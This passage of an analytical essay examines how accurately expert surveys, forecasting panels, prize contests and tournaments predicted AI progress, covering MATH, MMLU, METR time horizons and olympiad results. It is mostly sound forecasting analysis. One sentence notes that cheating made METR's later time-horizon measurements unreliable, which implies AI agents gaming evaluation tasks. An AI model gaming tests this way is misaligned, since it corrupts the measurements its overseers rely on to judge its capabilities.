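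The gap between 19 and 24 years is not necessarily trend damping, because the first figure is for a typical research area, while the second is for "every task" and so depends on the slowest one. The 93-year figure is much harder to reconcile with what the same researchers said about their own fields. People can therefore cite the same survey as evidence that experts expect little change, by quoting 2116, or the opposite, by quoting 2047.

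### Who did not answer

About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not take part. One reader objected that researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replied that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them.

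These checks mainly address whether worried researchers inflated the survey's estimates of risk. Evidence about who was missing is more useful for judging the dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If those researchers also expect faster progress, as their chief executives do, both gaps made the published date somewhat too late. Neither gap is likely to have shifted the date by decades. People with strong opinions may also have chosen not to respond for reasons that no demographic check would detect.

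AI Impacts' invitations also linked to its earlier results. Respondents who followed the link could see the date predicted in the previous survey before giving their own, which may have made the predictions more stable from survey to survey than independent answers would have been.

### Milestones that researchers dated in advance

The same surveys asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander compared 32 median dates from the 2016 survey with events. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and he judged both forecasts exactly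 right. He concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias in either direction.

His table supports a less tidy conclusion when we group the milestones by the date the researchers gave:

| Median date in the 2016 survey | Milestones | Met early | Met on time | Met late or overdue | Open in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
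| 2026 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The dates in Alexander's table give eight late milestones, although he counted six, and three of the eight were late by a year or less. Researchers were too optimistic about the tasks they thought would come first. All six early arrivals were milestones dated 2026, which in 2023 could be early but not yet late. Counting before all the dates have passed therefore makes forecasts look too cautious. If AI had met just two of the nine open milestones by the end of 2026, most of the milestones dated 2026 would have arrived by their median date.

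The 2022 survey looks much worse. By Alexander's count, nine of its 32 milestones had come earlier than respondents expected by June 2023. None had come later, but none could have, because the earliest date respondents gave for any milestone was 2024. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% intervals, meaning that respondents had given each less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. With 32 milestones, accurate intervals would have produced about three such surprises at most. The judges who assessed the milestones credited ChatGPT with five of the nine, so these errors were not independent. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT came out within months of the survey.

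Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents gave 2027. Some may have assumed that the survey asked only about things that hadn't happened yet, and so read the question as describing a harder task. If respondents didn't know what AI could already do, their late dates are hardly evidence that they extended a trend too slowly.

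### Disputes over what had been achieved

Whether a milestone has been met is often a matter of opinion, and the totals depend on it. Alexander counts two milestones as met in the table for 2016 but as unmet in the table for 2022: transcribing accented speech as well as a person, and making a video of a scene from a new angle. Counting both as unmet would reduce the early arrivals in the 2016 survey from six to four, while counting both as met would increase the surprises in the 2022 survey from nine to eleven.

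Short descriptions of tasks can leave out a condition. For example, "Beat the best human Starcraft players" omits a requirement in Grace and colleagues' label for the task, which specifies playing from a video of the screen, as people do. A program that reads the positions of all the pieces directly from the game would not qualify.

The surveys also asked when each task would be feasible, which Grace and colleagues define as the date when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander instead recorded when an AI system actually did it, which makes forecasters look more over-optimistic than they were. His list of failures includes the video game *Angry Birds*, since researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players by then. The task may have been harder than it looked, or no leading laboratory may have cared enough to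 try.

Alexander suggests that many respondents had no worked-out view and chose a wait that sounded reasonable. If people always say "six years" about a problem that seems hard but manageable, their predicted dates move later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if respondents kept to a fixed date, and six years, as expected if they kept to a fixed wait. The date for writing a school essay moved from 2023 to 2025 just before AI began writing them, but the date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, moved earlier, from 2051 to 2027. Choosing a wait because it sounds reasonable would produce forecasts that are too late whenever progress speeds up, even if the forecaster has no opinion about trends.

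Respondents to the 2023 survey, who had seen ChatGPT, gave dates for 32 repeated tasks that were one year earlier on average than in the previous survey, with 21 dates earlier and 11 later. Even so, of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023. Respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model without help. The growth in METR's time horizons since then makes early arrival plausible for both, but no one appears to have repeated Alexander's exercise. New judges could now assess the nine open milestones from 2016, which include reading text aloud like a person, assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres.

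### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel, LEAP, to avoid some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track numerical beliefs about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Many questions have resolution criteria and dates within a few years. Mostly the same people answer each time, so changes in the sample should explain less of the difference between waves.

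The expert group began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research. Weighting makes the group match the population on measured characteristics, but it cannot correct for its members' greater interest in surveys.

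In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Three examples show the size of the difference:

| Forecast | Starting value | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 4.1% (2024) | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, end of 2030 | 0.27% (2024) | 20% | 12% |
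| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of electricity or cars | none | 63% | 43% |

The public group expected substantial change, forecasting a 44-fold increase for autonomous vehicles in six years. A forecast lower than the experts' is not evidence of bias, since the experts' forecast may turn out to be too high. These questions won't be resolved until 2030.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they tended to expect less progress. The experts' forecasts varied little between professional groups. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The panel's medians do not show the scepticism about AI often attributed to economists, or the enthusiasm often attributed to industry staff.

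The panel's median forecasts don't follow a single rule, either. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% that the past trend implied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth wave, reports a nearly unchanged forecast for junior hiring. People with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected 7.8% in 2040. But the same panel expected the capacity of large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, in the upper half of the International Energy Agency's range, so it would be wrong to describe these experts as generally unable to imagine change.

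### The first outcomes

The panel's forecasts of benchmark scores have so far been less accurate. In November and December 2025, the institute asked experts to predict the best score any model would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on one set of problems, about five years earlier than forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

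According to a comment below the report, that set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The previous four best models had each solved one problem, or about 7%, and together they had solved three different ones. The median expert's forecast of 14% therefore amounts to about two problems, twice the no-change forecast.

With only 15 problems in a set, a model with a true success rate of 14% would still solve at least five (33%) by luck about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best result from any model on any set, which makes a lucky high score more likely. If ten such models each attempted an independent set, the chance that at least one would reach 33% is roughly 40%. Forecasters should have allowed for this, because they knew only the highest score would count. Their forecast was too low for the question, but the result is weaker evidence that they misjudged what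 AI can do.

The panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The best measured value had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, and doubling every four months would bring it to about 12 hours by the end of the year. The median would be accurate only if growth had almost stopped in May. The final result may depend on which measurements count, because cheating and a shortage of long tasks made METR's later figures unreliable.

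In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that FrontierMath would be saturated by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. The panelists had made their forecasts before the correction, when faulty problems put a near-perfect score out of reach, so they were forecasting results on a harder test than the one Astra took. Even so, the minority was much closer than the majority, who again expected too little progress.

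These three cases all concern benchmarks or similar tests, come from a period of fast progress, and are the ones that attracted attention. Judging the panel fairly requires a complete list of its resolved questions, including those about adoption, investment and employment. The institute had not published such a list by the time of its fourth report.

### When forecasters doubt the benchmark

In the fifth wave, published in February 2026, the institute asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' mark on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. This order was unusual, since superforecasters usually expect less progress than experts do.

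Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish". The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but it quotes their written reasons. Several thought that AI would pass the human mark early because of how the test works. The human mark dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck.

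Someone can expect a benchmark score to rise quickly and also believe the rise will mean little. If the same person predicts that general AI is far off, the two forecasts may look inconsistent to a reader who measures progress by benchmark scores.

### Dates that nobody can score yet

In April and May 2026, the institute asked LEAP's members about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

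News reports tend to leave out the condition attached to a forecast. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050. That person's unconditional 50% date is therefore later than 2050. The definition also makes the date later, because a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay it.

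A much looser definition of AGI produces a very different answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small and shouldn't be taken to represent the whole field, but the 2026 panel that gave 2050 was clearly answering a different question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% date of around 2040 to 2050 from a survey taken in 2012 and 2013. The 2026 panel gave nearly the same date after more than a decade of rapid progress, though the definition and the respondents were different.

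Metaculus has run two popular questions on general AI since 2020. The easier one has four conditions, including a Turing test and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one also requires expert-level answers in any subject and the assembly of a physical model. Their medians have swung widely. According to Alexander, the median for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose again. It dropped sharply in the spring of 2022, when Google published results showing that larger models kept improving as expected, and barely changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

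Both medians moved later in 2025 and 2026, while benchmark scores rose. In late July 2026, the medians were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. Some movement of this kind is normal and need not mean that forecasters are refusing to accept the evidence. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is about 6.6 years. After a year without the event, the median wait is still about 6.6 years, so the median date has moved one year later even though the forecaster has not changed their mind. The median for the easier question may also have moved later because developers have little reason to meet its video game and Turing test conditions.

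Whether the distant dates reflect status-quo bias therefore depends on the reasons behind them. A respondent could reasonably give a late date because benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to mark, scores depend on the harness, and agents that do well on METR's tasks remain unreliable in ordinary work. But respondents also give dates decades apart for nearly identical questions, move their dates later as time passes, and have made forecasts that were too low on several near-term tests, which suggests bias.

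The near-term tests can help separate the two explanations. A panelist who thinks that benchmarks mislead has no reason to underestimate the scores themselves, and would predict a high score on LiveCodeBench Pro but little change in how programmers work. The median expert predicted a low score, and doubts about what benchmarks mean cannot explain that error. The superforecasters' early date for ForecastBench fits the considered view much better. LEAP's forecasts for working hours and autonomous vehicles will provide a further test in 2030. If benchmark scores keep exceeding the panel's medians while these two quantities do not, the panel will have underestimated the scores but been right to doubt that benchmarks measure AI's effect on daily life.

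## Prize contests on benchmark scores, 2019 to 2023

Unlike most surveys, prize contests pay people for accuracy. In each of two early contests for numerical forecasts of AI progress, forecasters underestimated several benchmark scores but overestimated other things.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a full probability distribution for each date. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund, split across the four dates with more going to the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payment was only about $80 per benchmark.

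MATH and MMLU tested competition mathematics and expert knowledge. Something Something v2 tested whether a system could recognise what happens in a video. The fourth benchmark, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured how often a system still classified small pictures correctly after someone had altered them slightly to fool it. The first results came in June 2022:

| Benchmark | Predicted | Achieved | Difference in points | Within the 90% interval? |
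|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Steinhardt found the result in the last line worrying because resistance to such tricks is a safety property, and it seemed to be improving more slowly than general ability. A 3.8-point shortfall on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

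Google published the 50.3% MATH score, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters' predictions for later years were also far too low. They expected 21% in June 2023, when the best eligible score was 69.6%, and 52% in June 2025. A Metaculus question on the same benchmark, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

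The forecasters had little reason to expect such a jump. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, quotes the creators of MATH, who had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Google trained Minerva further on mathematical and technical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The last step added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would still have scored about 33%, when the forecasters had thought even 20% extremely unlikely.

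### An expert who was more cautious than the crowd

When Steinhardt first saw the forecasts, he thought they were remarkably bold. His research group had released MATH, and he had expected it to stay hard for some time. He wrote that he was not sure even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included a score of 50%. He assumed the forecasters knew better, but he called 80% by 2028 "wild".

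Steinhardt expected less progress than the forecasters did, and he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have expected even less, because he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is weak evidence of what other researchers expected, since nobody had recorded their forecasts in advance. Planned Obsolescence looked for similar predictions by other researchers and found none.

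The forecasters may also have done badly because the prizes were small, because they lacked skill, or because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt had evidence against all three. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software without such limits. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, four years before the forecast date. Eli Lifland, who entered the Hypermind contest, said that he had not used the full width available for MATH. He thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. The limit mattered more for MMLU, where Lifland gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen within his 90% interval without it.

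A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that forecasters would have done better to start from how quickly scores on other benchmarks rose in their first year, since researchers had tried few models on MATH by 2021. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The reader admitted thinking of this only afterwards, and one example chosen in hindsight does not show how common such jumps are. Still, the example would have been a reason to give high scores more probability, even in a forecast with a low median.

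### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, after an hour's exercise with his research group. He also recorded the medians on Metaculus and Hypermind at the time:

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | similar to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

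He estimated the MATH figure in several ways. Extending the past rate of progress gave 85%. He thought gains usually slow down after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the improvements he could think of also gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus forecast was higher.

He had deliberately damped the trend, and on MATH this worked. Progress continued at about 55% of the pace he had calculated, so the undamped trend would have been 15 points too high. For MMLU he assumed three-quarters of the earlier pace, but progress sped up from about 1.2 points a month to 1.6. His forecast was still close because he had noticed that the two best existing models had different strengths. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects,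 which made up a third of the test. Taking the better model for each part would already have given 74.2%. He remarked at the time that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low because it was below this combined score.

Steinhardt (2023) reviewed the results in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The true score was at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had expected a slightly higher score on MATH and a slightly lower one on MMLU, but neither result was a surprise. He ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters from a 2022 tournament that had asked about the same benchmarks, and Hypermind.

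This ranking is only a rough guide. Steinhardt compared the distributions by eye rather than scoring them, and the tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so he had to guess how accurate its forecasts would be. He had also adjusted his own forecast towards the Metaculus one, so the two weren't independent. The clearest finding is Hypermind's poor result on MMLU. Its forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his published reasoning, but the outcome was again far outside their distribution. One participant wondered whether the platform had counted old forecasts that nobody had updated. The participant also pointed out that the platform displayed the current record, which may have lowered the estimates of less informed forecasters.

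### Checking the reasons as well as the number

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been nearly right for the right reasons. In 2022 he had estimated how many points each possible improvement might add to the MATH score. In 2023 he estimated where the actual gain had come from:

| Source of improvement | Forecast in 2022 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
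| A better way to choose among many answers | 8, possibly 25 | none that counted |
| More mathematical text in the final training | about 5 | −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data to go with the larger model | not considered | 2 |

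The estimates for 2023 add up to 18 points, a little less than the actual rise of 19.3. They are guesses, because OpenAI had published few details of GPT-4, the model that set the record.

He forgot to account for additional general training data. He had worked out what a larger model would gain if the amount of data stayed the same, but developers usually train larger models on more data. He also hadn't considered that a new model could be worse in some respect. The record-setting system used 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text in its final training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. A better way to choose among answers, which he had expected to help most, did appear, but the contest's rules excluded it.

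Some of these errors cancelled out, so Steinhardt's total was more accurate than his understanding of its parts. He called his reasoning "good but not great". His explanation for MMLU was more accurate. He had expected the gain to come mainly from general improvements to language models, and GPT-4 set the record with no training specific to the test.

He also became more optimistic about experts. The year before, he had attributed low expectations to them based on informal conversations. The forecasts he reviewed in 2023 were numerical and carried a small reward for accuracy. People may think harder when they have to write down a number, and researchers who agree to make formal forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

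### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded Steinhardt's contest and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The questions covered outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the site's combined forecast for each question when it closed to new predictions.

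The questions covered four kinds of quantity: benchmark scores; computing power, such as the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers; the number of papers that researchers would post in some branch of machine learning; and economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies.

For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell, reversing the scale when a lower number meant faster progress. He used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether these percentiles were evenly spread. The test finds the largest gap between the share of outcomes that fell below a given percentile and the share that should have. Across all 69 questions, the gap was too small to be evidence of bias.

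The test isn't very sensitive. With 69 independent questions, the gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if 65% of the outcomes had landed above the median forecast, the result could still have been non-significant.

In this case, errors in opposite directions also cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic quantities, though by no more than chance could explain. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, with some doubt about the economic questions. When a forecast was too high, it was often much too high. Outcomes below the median fell in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution more often than between the 10th and 50th percentiles, a range that should have contained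 four times as many.

### How accurate the Metaculus forecasts were

Prieto also compared the tournament's log scores with those for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. In the version he used, a forecast scores 0 if it spreads probability evenly over the permitted range, and above 0 if it puts more probability near the true value. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 across the site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above 0. Accuracy was no worse for questions that closed longer before they resolved, and no better for questions with more forecasters.

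Prieto concluded that the forecasters had done only slightly better than chance. In a comment on the forum version of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus employee objected that even a perfect forecast doesn't always score above 0. Someone who knows the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice outscores an even spread only two times out of three, because the even spread gives a higher probability to unlikely sums such as 2 or 12. Scoring above 0 70% of the time therefore isn't obviously poor. The employee also thought the comparison of averages unfair, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on Metaculus.

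The timing of a forecast can change a score considerably. Two commenters on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* calculated Metaculus's average Brier score for roughly the same questions, and one got 0.092 using the forecasts as they stood at resolution, while the other got 0.126 by including earlier ones. Metaculus defended its record in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), which found that its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical questions about AI clearly beat simple baselines. Prieto notes that they were still less accurate than the site's average for all subjects.

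Prieto had doubts about what his categories measured. Scientists use most of the top 500 supercomputers for simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips used to train AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Forecasters could therefore overestimate these quantities without overestimating AI progress. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about how people forecast once those systems were well known.

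### Earlier results that leaned the other way

Two years before Prieto, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. Dillon used the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid counting predictions made when the answer was already obvious. Of 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, 11 resolved positively, while the community's median probabilities implied about 17.5. If the questions were independent and those probabilities correct, 11 or fewer would resolve positively only 2.5% of the time. Dillon acknowledged that the questions were not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

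On his 16 numerical questions, the forecasters were overconfident but not biased in either direction. Eight outcomes were on the faster side of the forecast and eight on the slower. Only two, both about numbers of papers, fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. For 16 independent questions, so few would occur by chance about once in 500 times.

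Some of the developments failed to happen for mundane reasons. In one case, nobody seems to have tried to improve the score. In another, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required submitting the result to a journal, and nobody did. Half of the yes-or-no questions lasted 77 days or less, and over such a short period, a forecast of "no" is often right even when a field is moving quickly.

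Other analyses found little wrong. In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far*, Hobbhahn (2022) checked 22 Metaculus questions from the winter of 2020 to 2021, in the same four categories that Prieto used, and judged the forecasts reasonably accurate and well calibrated. Prieto also analyzed a smaller tournament from late 2019 and early 2020, in which leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered 34 questions that later resolved. He found no sign of bias in their forecasts. Their average log score on numerical questions was 1.766, well above the later tournament's.

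### Records, totals and single breakthroughs

Much of the difference between these results may come from the kind of quantity being forecast. A benchmark record is the best score that anyone has achieved, so one successful team can raise it by 40 points in a day, and it never falls. The number of papers is the sum of thousands of people's work, so it rarely jumps. When a question asks whether something will happen within 77 days, the answer is yes only if someone attempts it, succeeds and publishes in time. Forecasters who allow too little for sudden jumps will tend to underestimate records, but this does no harm when they forecast totals.

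Because a record score can't fall, a single result can also decide several forecasts. When Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, the forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024 were certain to be too low, and the forecast of 52% for 2025 was almost certain to be. The four errors on MATH are therefore not independent.

The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. If the four forecasts for June 2022 had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of two or more results exceeding the upper limits of their 90% intervals would have been about 1.4%. If MATH and MMLU were bound to rise together, it would have been about 5%. The true chance was probably between the two, because the records came from different models, Minerva and Chinchilla, but both benefited from the general improvement of large language models. In June 2023, both records came from GPT-4. If OpenAI had released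 it four months later, Steinhardt and Metaculus might have overestimated both scores, and Steinhardt's ranking might have been different.

The Metaculus tournament had many more questions, but splitting them into four categories makes each group small. The Metaculus employee who commented on Prieto's analysis rightly asked how likely forecasters were to underestimate benchmarks again in a new set of questions of similar size. A later survey gives a partial answer. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI.

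## Tournaments scored against outcomes, 2022 to 2026

The prize contests asked mainly about AI, and most entrants were keen forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a broader competition about threats to humanity's survival. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and "domain experts" (specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics). Because both groups answered questions on all four subjects, we can check whether they expected too little change in general or only in AI.

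### The tournament of 2022

The tournament ran from June to October, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate near-term forecasts, persuasive arguments and correct guesses about what other people would predict. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the organisers needed such prizes because they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

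The institute also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

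| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold at the olympiad, so 2.3% is presumably the probability they gave to a win by 2025.

The benchmark figures are harder to interpret because the institute's summary does not specify which scores they cover. A numerical forecast gives almost no probability to any exact score, so 9.3% must be the probability of some range. The natural choice is the actual score or anything higher. The MATH result would then be at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 79th percentile of the experts'. All three benchmark results would be inside both groups' 90% intervals, and the experts' forecast for QuALITY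 would be only slightly too low, with the result at the 57th percentile. If the institute instead used a narrow band around each score, even a very good forecast might have given that band only 20% or 30%.

On the first reading, both groups expected too little progress on all four questions, and superforecasters were further off on each one. The four errors are not independent, because better language models raised all three benchmark scores. Most of the tournament took place after Minerva's jump on MATH, so participants had a warning that Steinhardt's forecasters lacked in 2021.

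Forecasters also seem to have underestimated spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert $60 million. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 had reportedly already cost $63 million. The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts implied that spending would then grow by 6% to 11% a year until 2050, whereas Epoch AI's default assumption was 34% to 91%. That is strong trend damping, but it may still prove right over such a long period.

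### Too much progress expected in climate technology

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

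Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts are therefore not evidence that they were better forecasters in general. The climate results also count against the idea that people always expect too little change. One possible reason for the difference is that total carbon capture grows one plant at a time, while an AI benchmark record can jump in a day.

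### What the olympiad medal showed

Superforecasters had considered the olympiad result the least likely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that it nevertheless revealed little new capability. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

Epoch AI's argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had only one hard problem. Chen gave ratings between 5 and 25 to the five problems that AI systems solved, and 50 to the sixth, which none of them solved. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or lower.

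AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the first five. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. A year earlier, Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems at the international olympiad, including one rated 40. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 2025 problem rated 25 in one of four attempts, although each attempt was the one the model rated best of 32 drafts.

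Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability. The experimental models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they wrote five proofs without a logical gap. The proofs were not very elegant. For the easiest problem, Chen's solution reduces the general case to a simple one in one sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

Epoch AI argues convincingly that little changed in the months before the medal, but that doesn't excuse forecasts made in 2022. If AI systems had the necessary skills before July 2025, they had improved even faster than the date of the medal suggests. The argument does show that luck affected the date. With a second hard problem in the set, the same models might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' low probability would have seemed reasonable for longer, though probably for only one more year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through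 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems earned perfect scores at the next olympiad.

### Superforecasters, experts and simple rules

A few months before the tournament, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) distinguished three claims about skilled forecasters: that they beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. ("technicalities" is a pseudonym.) The 38 resolved questions support only the claim about the public.

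The institute also collected forecasts from educated members of the public, who on average scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. If participants' scores were normally distributed, that would be about the 3rd percentile.

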